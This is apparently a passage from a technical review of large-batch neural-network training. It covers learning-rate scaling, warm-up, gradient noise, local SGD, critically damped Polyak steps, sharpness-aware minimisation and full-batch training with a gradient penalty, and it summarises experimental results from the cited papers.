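A PAC-Bayes measure also need not reflect what makes a task hard. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) found that a leading measure took nearly the same values for a 50-layer network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were clearly different. A different bound, based on the probability that random weights fit the training data, ranked the three datasets correctly. But that probability doesn't depend on how the network is trained, so it can't explain the generalisation gap.

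## Can the learning rate or added noise steer large-batch training?

The experiments by Kaur and colleagues suggest that gradient noise can affect test accuracy in ways that λmax doesn't measure. If so, restoring the noise might help large-batch training whether or not it leads to a flatter minimum. The easiest way to restore it is to raise the learning rate η along with the batch size B, because the strength of the noise depends on η/B.

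### Square-root scaling and longer training

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry's *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) tested three changes to large-batch training, adding them one at a time. The large batch had 4,096 examples, and the small batch had 128 (256 for one network).

The first change was to multiply the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the batch size grew. The noise in one update has variance η²σ²/B, so this rule keeps the variance constant. Going from 128 to 4,096 examples raises the learning rate by a factor of 5.7.

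The second was ghost batch normalisation, which splits the large batch into groups of 128 and normalises the signals in each group by that group's mean and variance. All the groups still contribute to a single gradient. The function being trained then doesn't depend on the batch size, whereas it did in the 2016 experiments.

The third was to train the large-batch run for 16 or 32 times as many epochs, so that it had as many updates as the small-batch run. The table gives validation accuracy.

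| Network and dataset | Small batch | Large batch | + higher learning rate | + ghost normalisation | + longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| C1, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| C3, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
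| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

The first two changes left a gap of 0.7 to 3.8 points, and longer training closed almost all of it. The experiment shows that the gap is avoidable, but a large-batch run with as many updates as a small-batch run uses 16 or 32 times as much computation and loses the main advantage of large batches, which is needing fewer updates.

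Hoffer and colleagues measured how far the weights moved from their starting point, not sharpness, and found that this distance grew with the logarithm of the number of updates at every batch size. They explain this by supposing that the weights have to cross higher barriers the further they go, so reaching a wide minimum takes many updates. The logarithmic growth is weak evidence for barriers because, as they acknowledge, it also occurs in logistic regression on separable classes, where the loss has no barriers.

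The comparison is also uneven because only the large-batch runs used ghost normalisation. Earlier work cited in *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that it improves small-batch training too, so the remaining gap looks smaller than it is.

### Linear scaling and warm-up

In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) instead multiplied the learning rate by k whenever they multiplied the batch size by k. They reason that one large step then has about the same effect as k small ones, provided the gradients hardly change over those small steps. The rule also preserves the noise, because it leaves the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, unchanged.

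Linear scaling preserves the noise per epoch, while square-root scaling preserves the noise per update. Linear scaling is therefore the natural choice when the number of epochs is fixed, as it was for Goyal and colleagues. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, which takes about 450,000 updates with batches of 256 and 14,000 with batches of 8,192.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Warm-up | Validation error |
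|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | none | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | none needed | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square root) | gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear) | none | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear) | constant | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear) | gradual | 23.74% |

Gradual warm-up starts at the small-batch learning rate and raises it by an equal amount at every step for five epochs. Constant warm-up holds the rate at 0.1 for five epochs and then jumps to 3.2. With gradual warm-up, the large-batch run came within 0.14 points of the small-batch run. It finished in an hour on 256 processors, while the small-batch run took 29 hours on 8. Each processor normalised its 32 images separately, which has the same effect as ghost normalisation.

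Leaving the learning rate unchanged gave by far the worst result, so comparing batch sizes at a fixed learning rate can greatly exaggerate the harm done by large batches. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty on ImageNet is optimisation, not generalisation, because the training curves matched whenever the final errors did. They measured error but not sharpness.

The linear scaling rule fails when the gradient changes too much over k small steps. In a direction with curvature λ, k small steps with learning rate η multiply the distance from the minimum by (1 − ηλ)ᵏ, and one large step with learning rate kη multiplies it by 1 − kηλ. With η = 0.1, k = 32 and no momentum, these factors are 0.72 and 0.68 if λ is 0.1, so the large step is a good approximation of the small ones. If λ is 1, they are 0.03 and −2.2, so the small steps converge and the large step overshoots.

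This also suggests why warm-up has to be gradual. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 3.2 lowers the full-batch stability cap on sharpness, 2/η, from 20 to about 0.6. A slow rise gives the self-stabilising oscillations time to move the weights into flatter regions, while a sudden jump leaves the sharpness far above the cap. Goyal and colleagues saw the training error spike right after constant warm-up ended and the learning rate jumped. If this explanation is right, successful linear scaling makes the minimum flatter, but their experiments don't test it.

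Even with gradual warm-up, error rose once the batch size exceeded 8,192. It reached 24.79% at 16,384, and training diverged beyond 65,536. Using a dataset about five times as large did not noticeably raise the 8,192 limit. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports a lower limit for AlexNet, an older image network, which was difficult to scale beyond batches of about 2,000 because training diverged at the higher learning rates.

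Lin, Patel and colleagues (2018), in *Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD*, point to another weakness of the rule. The noise is proportional to (η/B)(1 − B/n), where n is the size of the training set, so it shrinks as the batch approaches the full dataset even if η/B stays the same. This correction is too small to explain the breakdown on ImageNet, where a batch of 16,384 out of 1.28 million images weakens the noise by only 1.3%.

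### What remains after tuning

*Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* made a fairer comparison by tuning each batch size separately. It trained more than 168,000 models, usually trying 100 combinations of learning rate, momentum and other settings for each batch size. The best learning rate, adjusted for momentum, tended to rise with batch size but in some cases fell, and it did not consistently follow either the linear or the square-root rule.

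The best batch size depended on the training budget. Small batches had lower error when the number of epochs was fixed, because they made more updates, while large batches had lower error when the number of updates was fixed, because they processed more data. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the budget was large enough for performance to level off, the remaining differences were so small that chance could explain them.

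Large batches sometimes needed extra regularisation. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached an error of 25% with batches above 16,384 only with label smoothing, which trains the network to give slightly less confident answers. Label smoothing lowered error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and made no visible difference at small ones.

In other experiments, tuning and longer training did not close the gap. When Lin and colleagues tuned the learning rate for batches of 4,096 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was still about 2 points lower than with small batches, and training for more steps did not remove the difference. *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks* cites similar gaps beyond certain batch sizes, even with exponentially longer training. On this evidence, tuning removes most of the gap at moderate batch sizes but is unreliable at very large ones.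 These comparisons measured only accuracy or error, so they do not show whether the tuned large-batch minima were flatter.

### Adding noise to the gradient

The simplest way to add noise directly, without changing the learning rate, is to add an independent Gaussian random number to each component of the gradient. The researchers who tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet did this before they tried label smoothing, and it did not control overfitting at large batch sizes.

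A likely reason is that independent noise has the wrong structure. SGD's own noise comes from differences between examples, which also make the curvature vary from batch to batch. Gaussian noise also failed to keep λmax low in Andreyev and Beneventano's experiments.

Hoffer and colleagues tried a method that preserves this structure. They multiplied each example's gradient by its own random number zᵢ, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance s²:

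g = (1/B) Σ zᵢ∇ℓᵢ

Multiplying each example's gradient by a random Gaussian number with mean 1 and variance s² leaves the average update unchanged and scales the noise covariance by about 1 + s² without changing its shape. To make a batch of 4,096 as noisy as a batch of 128, s² must be 31. About 43% of the multipliers are then negative, so on any given step nearly half the examples contribute a term that pushes the weights towards higher loss on those examples.

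Multiplicative noise gave about the same accuracy as square-root scaling of the learning rate. Because this noise doesn't change the average step, the similar result suggests that square-root scaling helps mainly through noise. Matching the noise per update therefore did not close the gap by itself. Dropout and label noise, which change the shape of the covariance, did not reduce the gap. Lin and colleagues add that earlier methods of noise injection had not fully closed it even on CIFAR, including a computationally intensive one that samples noise with a covariance estimated from the data.

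Label noise may have failed because it moves the weights too slowly, even though theorems show that it leads SGD towards a low Hessian trace. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?*, consider classification in which each label has a fixed chance of being replaced by a wrong one. In their equation, once the weights are near the manifold of minima, each step moves them down the gradient of the trace by η²/(4B) times that gradient. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a batch size B of 4,096, that factor is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, so a few thousand updates would hardly move the weights unless the gradient is very large.

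### Local SGD

Local SGD brings back small-batch noise while keeping all the processors busy. Engineers first used it to reduce communication between processors, or workers. Lin and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Each of K workers starts with the same weights.
2. Each worker takes H steps of SGD on its own small batches, without communicating.
3. The workers average their weights, and the cycle starts again.

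With H = 1, this is ordinary large-batch training, because averaging the weights after one step is the same as averaging the gradients. With a larger H, the workers follow different paths between averages.

Lin and colleagues found that local SGD with many workers and a large H could have trouble reducing the training loss early on, so they proposed post-local SGD, which starts with ordinary large-batch training and switches to local steps when the learning rate first drops. The table gives test accuracy for 16 workers with batches of 128 examples each, 2,048 in total. The small-batch runs used 256. All runs processed the same number of examples, and Lin and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both baselines.

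| Network and dataset | Small batch | Large batch | Post-local, H = 16 | Post-local, H = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.63% | 92.48% | 92.80% | 93.02% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.41% | 94.36% | 94.43% | 94.58% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.89% | 95.43% | 95.94% | 95.76% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 68.84% | 68.17% | 69.24% | 69.38% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.85% | 74.08% | 74.45% | 75.03% |
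| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 79.78% | 79.31% | 80.28% | 80.65% |

Post-local SGD beat large-batch training in every case and usually beat small-batch training too. The gains on CIFAR-10 were small compared with the variation between the three runs for each figure, but the gains on CIFAR-100 were clearer. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 75.87% to 76.18% with batches of 4,096 and did not change meaningfully with batches of 8,192.

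Lin and colleagues also found that ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 had lower Hessian eigenvalues after post-local SGD than after large-batch training. Flatness and accuracy therefore improved together, but this does not show that flatness raised the accuracy, because local steps also change the noise.

Gu and colleagues explain how local steps could have this effect. Near a manifold of minima, SGD's noise makes the weights drift steadily along the manifold and also wander at random. A worker with a batch of B/K has K times the noise variance of the full batch, so its drift and the variance of its wandering are both K times as large. Averaging the workers' weights preserves the drift, because they all drift in the same direction, but cuts the variance of the wandering back to the large-batch level, because they wander independently.

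The full K-fold drift appears only if the workers run long enough between averages. For a direction with curvature λ, the theory multiplies the drift by

1 + (K − 1)ψ(2ηHλ), where ψ(x) = (e⁻ˣ − 1 + x)/x

The function ψ rises from 0 towards 1 as x grows. With 16 workers, the drift is about 1.7 times the large-batch drift when 2ηHλ is 0.1, 6.5 times when it is 1, and 14.5 times when it is 10.

Gu and colleagues prove that local SGD follows the corresponding equation for on the order of 1/η² steps as η goes to zero with ηH held constant. The proof assumes a smooth loss, bounded gradients, and a smooth, compact manifold of minima, with the loss curving upwards in every direction off the manifold. They separately hypothesize that stronger drift improves test accuracy, which they expect to hold for standard networks and datasets but not always.

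Their experiments support the conditions in the theory. Local SGD beat large-batch SGD when the learning rate was small, training was long and H was well tuned. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 4,096 and H = 750, it raised test accuracy by 1.1 points at the learning rate that was best for SGD. On ImageNet, with batches of 8,192 and H = 26, the gain was 0.3 points. The advantage on CIFAR-10 disappeared at a learning rate of 1.6, even when training started from a partly trained network. These experiments compared test accuracy, so the claim about sharpness rests on the theory.

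The conditions also help settle a dispute about when to switch to local SGD. Lin and colleagues recommended switching at the first drop in the learning rate, but Ortiz and colleagues (2021) found that this could hurt accuracy on ImageNet and that switching later worked better. The best time depends on the schedule, because the learning rate may still be too high after an early switch, while a late switch leaves too few steps for the drift to build up. For the same reason, local SGD can't close a gap that opens early in training, when the learning rate is high.

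### Oscillation instead of noise

A well-chosen step size can keep the weights moving near a valley floor without noise, by making them oscillate steadily across the valley. In the full-batch experiments at the edge of stability, this oscillation pushed the weights towards lower sharpness.

Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its own length:

w ← w − η∇L/‖∇L‖

Every step then has length η, however gentle the slope, so the weights can't settle at the bottom of the valley and end up jumping between two points on opposite sides. The loss is about ½λmax·x², where x is their displacement across the valley. For a given x, the loss is lower where λmax is lower, so each step also moves the weights slightly along the valley towards flatter minima. Averaged over a pair of jumps, this movement per step is η²/4 times the slope of log λmax along the valley.

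According to *A New Algorithmic Approach for Finding Flat Minima* (Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin, 2026), Arora and colleagues (2022) proved that a slightly perturbed version of the method follows this slope for a limited time as η goes to zero. But the jumps never shrink, so with a fixed η the loss generally can't converge to zero.

Caporali and colleagues designed a step size that lets the oscillation die down slowly. They call it critically damped Polyak, or CDP:

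η = 4e^(−κL) · L/‖∇L‖²

The last factor, L/‖∇L‖², is Polyak's classical step size for problems whose lowest loss is zero. The constant κ sets the damping.

The factor 4 sets the step size exactly to the stability threshold. Across the valley, L is ½λmax·x² and ‖∇L‖² is λmax²·x², so Polyak's step size is 1/(2λmax). Four times this is 2/λmax, which moves the weights from x to −x, on the other side of the valley and no closer to the bottom. With damping, each step multiplies x by 1 − 2e^(−κL), whose absolute value is slightly below 1, so the oscillation shrinks. As the loss falls, the damping weakens and the oscillation shrinks more slowly.

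On the surface ½(ab − 1)², the rule becomes η = 2e^(−κL)/(a² + b²). The sharpness at each minimum is a² + b², so the method adapts to the curvature without computing a Hessian. Starting from (2, 1), infinitesimal steps would keep a² − b² at 3 and end at a minimum with a sharpness of 3.6. Two undamped (κ = 0) CDP steps reduce a² − b² to 1.83. In the examples Caporali and colleagues plot from this start, damped runs move towards the flattest minimum, (1, 1), while the undamped run ends up oscillating around it permanently.

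### What the CDP theorem guarantees

Their theorem describes the position p of the nearest minimum. After k steps, the distance x from the manifold is at most of order 1/√k, and each step moves p by approximately

−x² · ∇log λmax

where the gradient is taken along the manifold. The theorem requires that:

- the lowest loss is zero and the minima form a smooth manifold
- the loss has five continuous derivatives and curves upwards in every direction off the manifold
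- the largest Hessian eigenvalue is strictly larger than the second
- training starts close enough to the manifold, with part of its displacement along the steepest direction, and stays in a bounded region
- κ is large enough.

CDP steps align the displacement with the steepest direction, so it does not have to lie entirely along that direction at the start. The guarantee has no time limit, unlike Arora and colleagues' guarantee for normalised gradient descent. But since x² shrinks like 1/k, the total drift grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the slope of log λmax stays about the same, going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps adds only as much drift as going from 100 to 1,000.

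Under further assumptions, training converges to a local minimum of sharpness, which may not be the flattest minimum. Caporali and colleagues give an example in which the sharpness along the manifold has local minima with values 2 and 6, and CDP can end at either, depending on where it starts.

### Sharpness and loss in language models

The main tests of CDP involved fine-tuning pretrained language models. The theorem doesn't apply to these models because cross-entropy loss need not reach its lowest value at any finite weights. The table shows results for GPT-2 after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, averaged over three runs. The cap limits how far the weights can move in one step.

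| Method | λmax after 50 steps | λmax after 400 steps | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1,475 | 1,475 | 3.73 |
| AdamW | 1,302 | 486 | 3.18 |
| Normalised gradient descent | 1,819 | 1,977 | 3.46 |
| CDP, κ = 1, cap 0.1 | 732 | 27 | 3.28 |
| CDP, κ = 0.5, cap 0.3 | 570 | 110 | 3.57 |

CDP with the tighter cap reached a sharpness 18 times lower than AdamW's, but its validation loss was 0.1 nats higher, which makes its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) about 10% higher. With looser caps of 0.3 or 1, one run in three moved away from the pre-trained weights and became sharper.

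Using CDP for only part of the run greatly reduced sharpness while barely changing perplexity. Caporali and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, for 2,610 steps. With Adam alone, the sharpness ended at 15,819 and the test perplexity at 12.159. With CDP for the first third of the steps and Adam for the rest, the sharpness was 2,138 and the perplexity 12.165. Normalised gradient descent, which had failed on GPT-2, reached a lower sharpness, 1,693, but a higher perplexity, 12.323.

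In these runs, a large reduction in sharpness did not improve test performance, but it may have made the model easier to compress. Simple rounding of the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity to 16.2 for the model trained with Adam and to 15.2 for the one trained with CDP and Adam. Caporali and colleagues call this comparison exploratory.

The results also provide little evidence about the generalisation gap. The Qwen2.5-0.5B runs used batches of only 8. A separate test trained small networks to imitate another network, using batch sizes of 256, 512 and 1,024, and CDP lowered sharpness by similar amounts at all three sizes. This is encouraging for large batches, but the test had no small-batch baseline trained without CDP. With a different scaling of the weights, known as mean-field, CDP consistently made such networks sharper.

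### When training becomes flat too early

Low sharpness can prevent a network from learning. Galli and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent, doubling or halving the step size until the loss was close to a set limit, which let the loss rise temporarily. They trained on 5,000 images at a time and measured both sharpness and test accuracy.

With the squared loss, the sharpness of their networks can't fall below 2 divided by the number of classes (0.2 for ten classes), because the curvature with respect to each output neuron's bias always has that value. Some runs reached this lower limit within 100 steps and then stayed at chance accuracy for many more. The gradients in the inner layers had almost vanished, so training could change little except the output biases.

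Keeping the step size below the number of classes prevented this. By the usual 2/η argument, the cap on sharpness then stays above the lowest possible sharpness, which leaves room for slightly sharper valleys. Runs that had been stuck reached low training loss and better test accuracy, with sharpness just above the limit.

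## Can a penalty on sharpness steer large-batch training?

A penalty on sharpness raises the training loss at sharp minima, whereas raising the learning rate, adding noise and taking local steps change only how the weights move. Keskar and colleagues considered such a penalty in 2016 but expected it to take too much computation. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), published in 2020, approximates it with only one extra gradient per update.

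### From the worst-case loss to SAM

The idea comes from robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst case within set limits. Instead of the loss at the weights w, training minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

max L(w + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Finding this maximum exactly would take a separate optimisation run before every update. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* replaces the search with a single step. Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so the displacement that raises it most points straight uphill:

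δ = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

A SAM update then goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at w and move uphill by a distance ρ.
2. Compute the gradient at the new point.
3. Return to w and apply the second gradient there: w ← w − η∇L(w + δ).

Since δ depends on w, the exact gradient of L(w + δ) would include a term with the Hessian. SAM leaves this term out as another shortcut. Each update requires two ordinary gradients instead of one, and the second can't start until the first is finished.

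To first order, the highest loss within a radius ρ of the current weights is L + ρ‖∇L‖, so SAM resembles a penalty on the length of the gradient. For example, on the two-weight surface ½(ab − 1)², the gradient at (a, b) = (2, 0.6) is (0.12, 0.40). With ρ = 0.1, SAM instead uses the gradient at the uphill point (2.03, 0.70), which is (0.29, 0.84). This gradient is about twice as long and puts a slightly larger share of the step into shrinking a, the larger weight. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the SAM step therefore reduces a² − b², which is zero at the flattest minima, about 14 times as much as an ordinary gradient step does.

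An earlier method, Entropy-SGD by Chaudhari and colleagues, rewards a low loss throughout the neighbourhood instead of penalising its worst point. It maximises the local entropy

log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w′ − w‖²) dw′

which is high when many points near w have a low loss. The constant γ sets how near they must be. At a minimum, in the quadratic approximation, each Hessian eigenvalue λ lowers the local entropy by ½ log(λ + γ), plus a constant. Every direction therefore counts, much as it does in the logarithm of a basin's volume, and making one steep direction 100 times steeper costs only about 2.3. The drawback is that estimating the gradient of the local entropy takes a series of noisy inner steps before every update, and each of them needs its own gradient.

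### What SAM minimises with the full batch

SAM takes two shortcuts, so it isn't obvious which kind of sharpness it reduces. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) compared three versions of the nearby loss. When ρ is small, each version favours a different kind of minimum among those on a manifold.

| Nearby point | Minima with the lowest nearby loss |
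|---|---|
| Worst direction | Lowest λmax |
| Uphill direction | Lowest value of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue |
| Average over random directions | Lowest Hessian trace |

The middle row follows from the fact that, right beside a minimum, the gradient can lie along the direction with the smallest nonzero curvature, where a step of length ρ raises the loss least. SAM's formula comes from this version, but full-batch SAM behaves differently because it leaves out a Hessian term. The two errors, using the gradient in place of the worst direction and omitting the Hessian term, together make full-batch SAM penalize λmax, the quantity that motivated the method.

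A quadratic bowl shows how this happens. In a direction with curvature λ, a SAM step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by

1 − ηλ − ηρλ²/‖∇L‖

As the weights approach the minimum, ‖∇L‖ shrinks and the last term grows, most of all in the steepest direction because it contains λ². The weights begin to jump from side to side along that direction, and their distance from the minimum settles at ηρλmax/(2 − ηλmax), where the factor is −1. Displacements in gentler directions die out. The gradient then points along the steepest direction, so the uphill step probes exactly the curvature that λmax measures. On a manifold of minima, each step also moves the weights along the manifold by approximately

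−(ηρ²/2)∇λmax

Wen and colleagues prove that full-batch SAM follows this path for on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps. They assume that the minima form a smooth manifold, that the loss curves upwards in every direction off it, and that the largest eigenvalue is strictly larger than the second. The proof also requires a small learning rate and a ρ that is small compared with the learning rate. Normalised gradient descent drifts similarly, but its drift per step is proportional to η², while SAM's is proportional to η.

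On the two-weight surface with η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, SAM starts next to (4, ¼), where the sharpness is 16, and takes about 9,000 steps to reduce the sharpness to just under 3. Label-noise SGD needed about 80,000 steps at the same learning rate.

SAM can also lower sharpness before training gets near a minimum. *SAM operates far from home* (2023) describes the control of large eigenvalues as an effect of the whole training path. The stability threshold gives one reason. In a variant of SAM that moves uphill by ρ∇L without dividing by the gradient's length, the factor above becomes 1 − ηλ(1 + ρλ), so full-batch training is stable only if

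λmax(1 + ρλmax) ≤ 2/η

With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.01, this lowers the cap on sharpness from 200 to 100.

### Single examples and the batch sizes in between

With a batch of one, SAM reduces the Hessian trace instead. Suppose the network has a single output and fits every example exactly. Each example's loss then curves in only one direction, and close to the minimum its gradient lies along that direction, so a SAM step on the example moves the weights in a direction that lowers the top eigenvalue of its Hessian. This eigenvalue equals the trace because the others are all zero. Averaged over all the examples, the weights drift down the gradient of the full Hessian's trace. Wen and colleagues prove this with high probability for small η and ρ, on the part of the manifold where the examples' output gradients are linearly independent.

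Minimizing the largest Hessian eigenvalue, λmax, can conflict with minimizing the trace. A minimum with non-zero eigenvalues 5, 5, 5 and 5 has a lower λmax than one with 8, 1, 1 and 1, but its trace is 20 instead of 11. Wen and colleagues compared full-batch and single-example SAM on a toy loss with two steep directions whose curvatures vary along the valley floor. Full-batch SAM moved to the point where the larger of the two curvatures was lowest, while single-example SAM moved to the point where their sum was lowest.

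What SAM minimises at the batch sizes people use, between one example and the full batch, is an open problem. One candidate is the average λmax of the individual batches' Hessians, which equals the trace for a batch of one and the ordinary λmax for the full batch. The argument for this would need every batch's gradient to line up with that batch's steepest direction. Wen and colleagues give an example with two quadratic losses whose steepest directions differ, so no single point meets this condition for both.

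The theory still suggests why large batches might weaken SAM's benefit. The generalisation bound that motivated SAM depends on the average rise in loss over random directions, which corresponds to the trace. The worst-case rise is an often loose upper limit on this average. A larger batch would therefore move SAM away from the average used in the bound. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* makes a related argument for a simple model, in which the variant of SAM that does not divide by the gradient's length regularises more strongly with single examples than with the full batch.

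### Separate perturbations within a large batch

Large-batch training can split the batch into groups of m examples, take a separate uphill step for each group instead of one for the whole batch, and average the gradients from all the uphill points into one update. A batch of 4,096 with m = 32 would have 128 separate uphill steps. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* calls the corresponding measure m-sharpness and reports that smaller groups tended to give better test accuracy. *mSAM* (2023) develops the same idea into a standalone method.

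In SAM, the group size m determines which curvature the perturbation responds to, and the total batch size determines how noisy the update is. When m = 1, the argument about single examples suggests that SAM should push towards a low Hessian trace at any batch size, because averaging the updates preserves their common drift.

The method also suits parallel hardware, although it still computes two gradients for every example. If each processor handles one group, it can compute its own uphill step without waiting for the others, and the processors need to share only the second gradient.

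### Test accuracy at large batch sizes

Results for SAM at large batch sizes seem to conflict. In *On the Effectiveness of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Large Mini-batches*, Chung, Park and colleagues compared SAM with SGD at a fixed step size after an exhaustive search over settings. SAM consistently did better, although its performance dropped badly with large batches. Kaur and colleagues found no gain from SAM with batches of 5,000 in their main experiments, even though it made the minima flatter.

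The experiments make different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Chung and colleagues compared the best SAM run with the best SGD run at each batch size. SAM becomes SGD as ρ goes to zero, so if the search includes small values of ρ, the best SAM run should almost never do worse than the best SGD run. Kaur and colleagues instead raised ρ at a given learning rate and tested whether accuracy rose as λmax fell. The architecture also matters, since adding batch normalisation to the same network restored the gain. In both studies, SAM worked less well with large batches.

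The number of updates may be part of the reason. SAM's drift along a manifold takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps, or 4,000 steps if η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05. On 50,000 images, that is about 10 epochs with batches of 128 and 400 epochs with batches of 5,000. But too few updates can't explain Kaur and colleagues' results, because λmax did fall in their large-batch runs.

SAM has had more favourable results with vision Transformers. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) introduced LookSAM, a variant of SAM that computes the uphill step only periodically. A version that also adjusts the perturbation layer by layer trained vision Transformers from scratch with batches of about 64,000 and reached competitive accuracy. SAM can therefore be useful at very large batch sizes, at least for this architecture.

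### Full-batch training with a gradient penalty

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) made the most thorough attempt to replace small batches with a penalty, in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch. Smith and colleagues had derived the penalty on batch gradients that small-batch SGD applies implicitly, (η/4) · E‖g_B‖². Geiping and colleagues added it explicitly, computing it over small, fixed blocks of examples. They approximated its gradient by moving a distance of 0.01 uphill on each block's loss, computing the gradient there, and subtracting the gradient at the original weights. The method closely resembles SAM with a separate perturbation for each block.

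The table shows how accuracy rose with changes to the full-batch procedure. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it, except the last, which is the small-batch baseline with batches of 128.

| Training | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch, small-batch settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, slower warm-up, higher learning rate | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
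| Penalty on blocks of 128, learning rate doubled again | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty on blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 95.68% |
| Small-batch SGD | 117,000 | 95.70% |

Gradient clipping shortens the gradient to a length of 0.25 whenever it is longer, which limits how far one update can move the weights. This reduced the damage from the instabilities of full-batch training. Longer training and clipping together closed about 18 points of the 20-point gap between the full-batch and small-batch results, so most of the gap came from optimisation. The penalty closed most of the rest. It also made a higher learning rate useful, whereas doubling the rate without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy, to 93.75%.

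Adding the penalty to small-batch SGD gave 95.81% accuracy, a change well within the variation between runs. This is consistent with small-batch training already having the penalty's effect. Geiping and colleagues also tried SAM in full-batch training but found no significant gain. The penalty may have worked better than SAM because it applies to each block's gradient, so it can depend on differences between examples that are averaged away in the full gradient.

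Random data augmentation alters the images at every pass, which could have supplied some noise. To remove this noise, Geiping and colleagues created ten fixed, altered copies of the dataset and trained on all of them at every step. This full-batch method reached 95.11% accuracy, against 95.20% for small-batch SGD on the same copies. Without any augmentation, it reached 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD at its usual settings and 90.07% for SGD after tuning. The recipe also beat small-batch SGD by 0.3 to 0.4 points on two deeper residual networks and a DenseNet. On VGG-16, with a higher clipping limit, it was half a point behind.

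These experiments show that good test accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not require gradient noise from small batches. They are weaker evidence about sharpness, because Geiping and colleagues judged flatness from plots of the loss along random directions, and such plots depend on the scale of the weights. The plots looked flatter after clipping and after adding the penalty. The penalty also does not distinguish among minima that fit every example exactly, whereas SAM does because it divides the gradient by its length before stepping uphill.

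The method does not save time. It makes ten times as many passes through the data as the small-batch baseline, and the penalty requires a second gradient for each block, so it computes about 20 times as many gradients in total. Geiping and colleagues present it as a test of theory and recommend SGD for practical use.

### Reducing SAM's cost

SAM's extra gradient is a serious problem for large-batch training, whose purpose is to save time. If a SAM update takes twice as long, doubling the batch size doesn't speed up training unless it more than halves the number of updates. Researchers have tried to reduce the extra time in several ways. LookSAM skips most of the uphill computations. Jo, Lim and Lee (2025), in *Asynchronous Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Fast and Accurate Deep Learning*, run the uphill computation in parallel with the update. Others use SAM for only part of the run.

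That last option works because SAM has most of its effect near the end of training, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late In Training*. Using SAM for only a few final epochs recovers nearly all of the benefit. Mastromichalakis (2026) repeated the comparison in *Temperon* with a large residual network on CIFAR-100. Using SAM for only the last 57 of 100 epochs gave a test accuracy of 82.34%, compared with 82.32% for SAM throughout, and reached 82% about a third sooner.

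These runs used batches of 128, so they don't show that a late start works as well with large batches. A large-batch run has fewer updates in its final epochs, so it has less time for slow drift. Starting SAM late also can't help where SAM itself doesn't help. In the same paper, using SAM throughout training lowered the average score of the language model RoBERTa on four fine-tuning tasks from 80.5 to 79.5. A smaller ρ prevented this drop but gave no gain. Pretraining a small GPT-2 model with SAM took 73% more time and brought only a tiny improvement.

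### Correcting the uphill direction

*Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) argues that SAM works because the gradient at the uphill point, when applied at the original weights, is a better guide to the highest nearby loss than the original gradient is. In a bowl with curvatures of 10 and 1, for example, the highest loss in a wide enough neighbourhood lies almost exactly along the steep axis. A starting gradient of (1, 1) is 45 degrees from that axis. After an uphill step of 0.1, the gradient is (1.71, 1.07), which is closer but still 32 degrees away.

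Taking more uphill steps can make the direction worse, because the uphill path may curve. A gradient computed at the end of a curved path may not point towards high loss when applied at the start. This would explain why SAM with several uphill steps has performed worse than expected.

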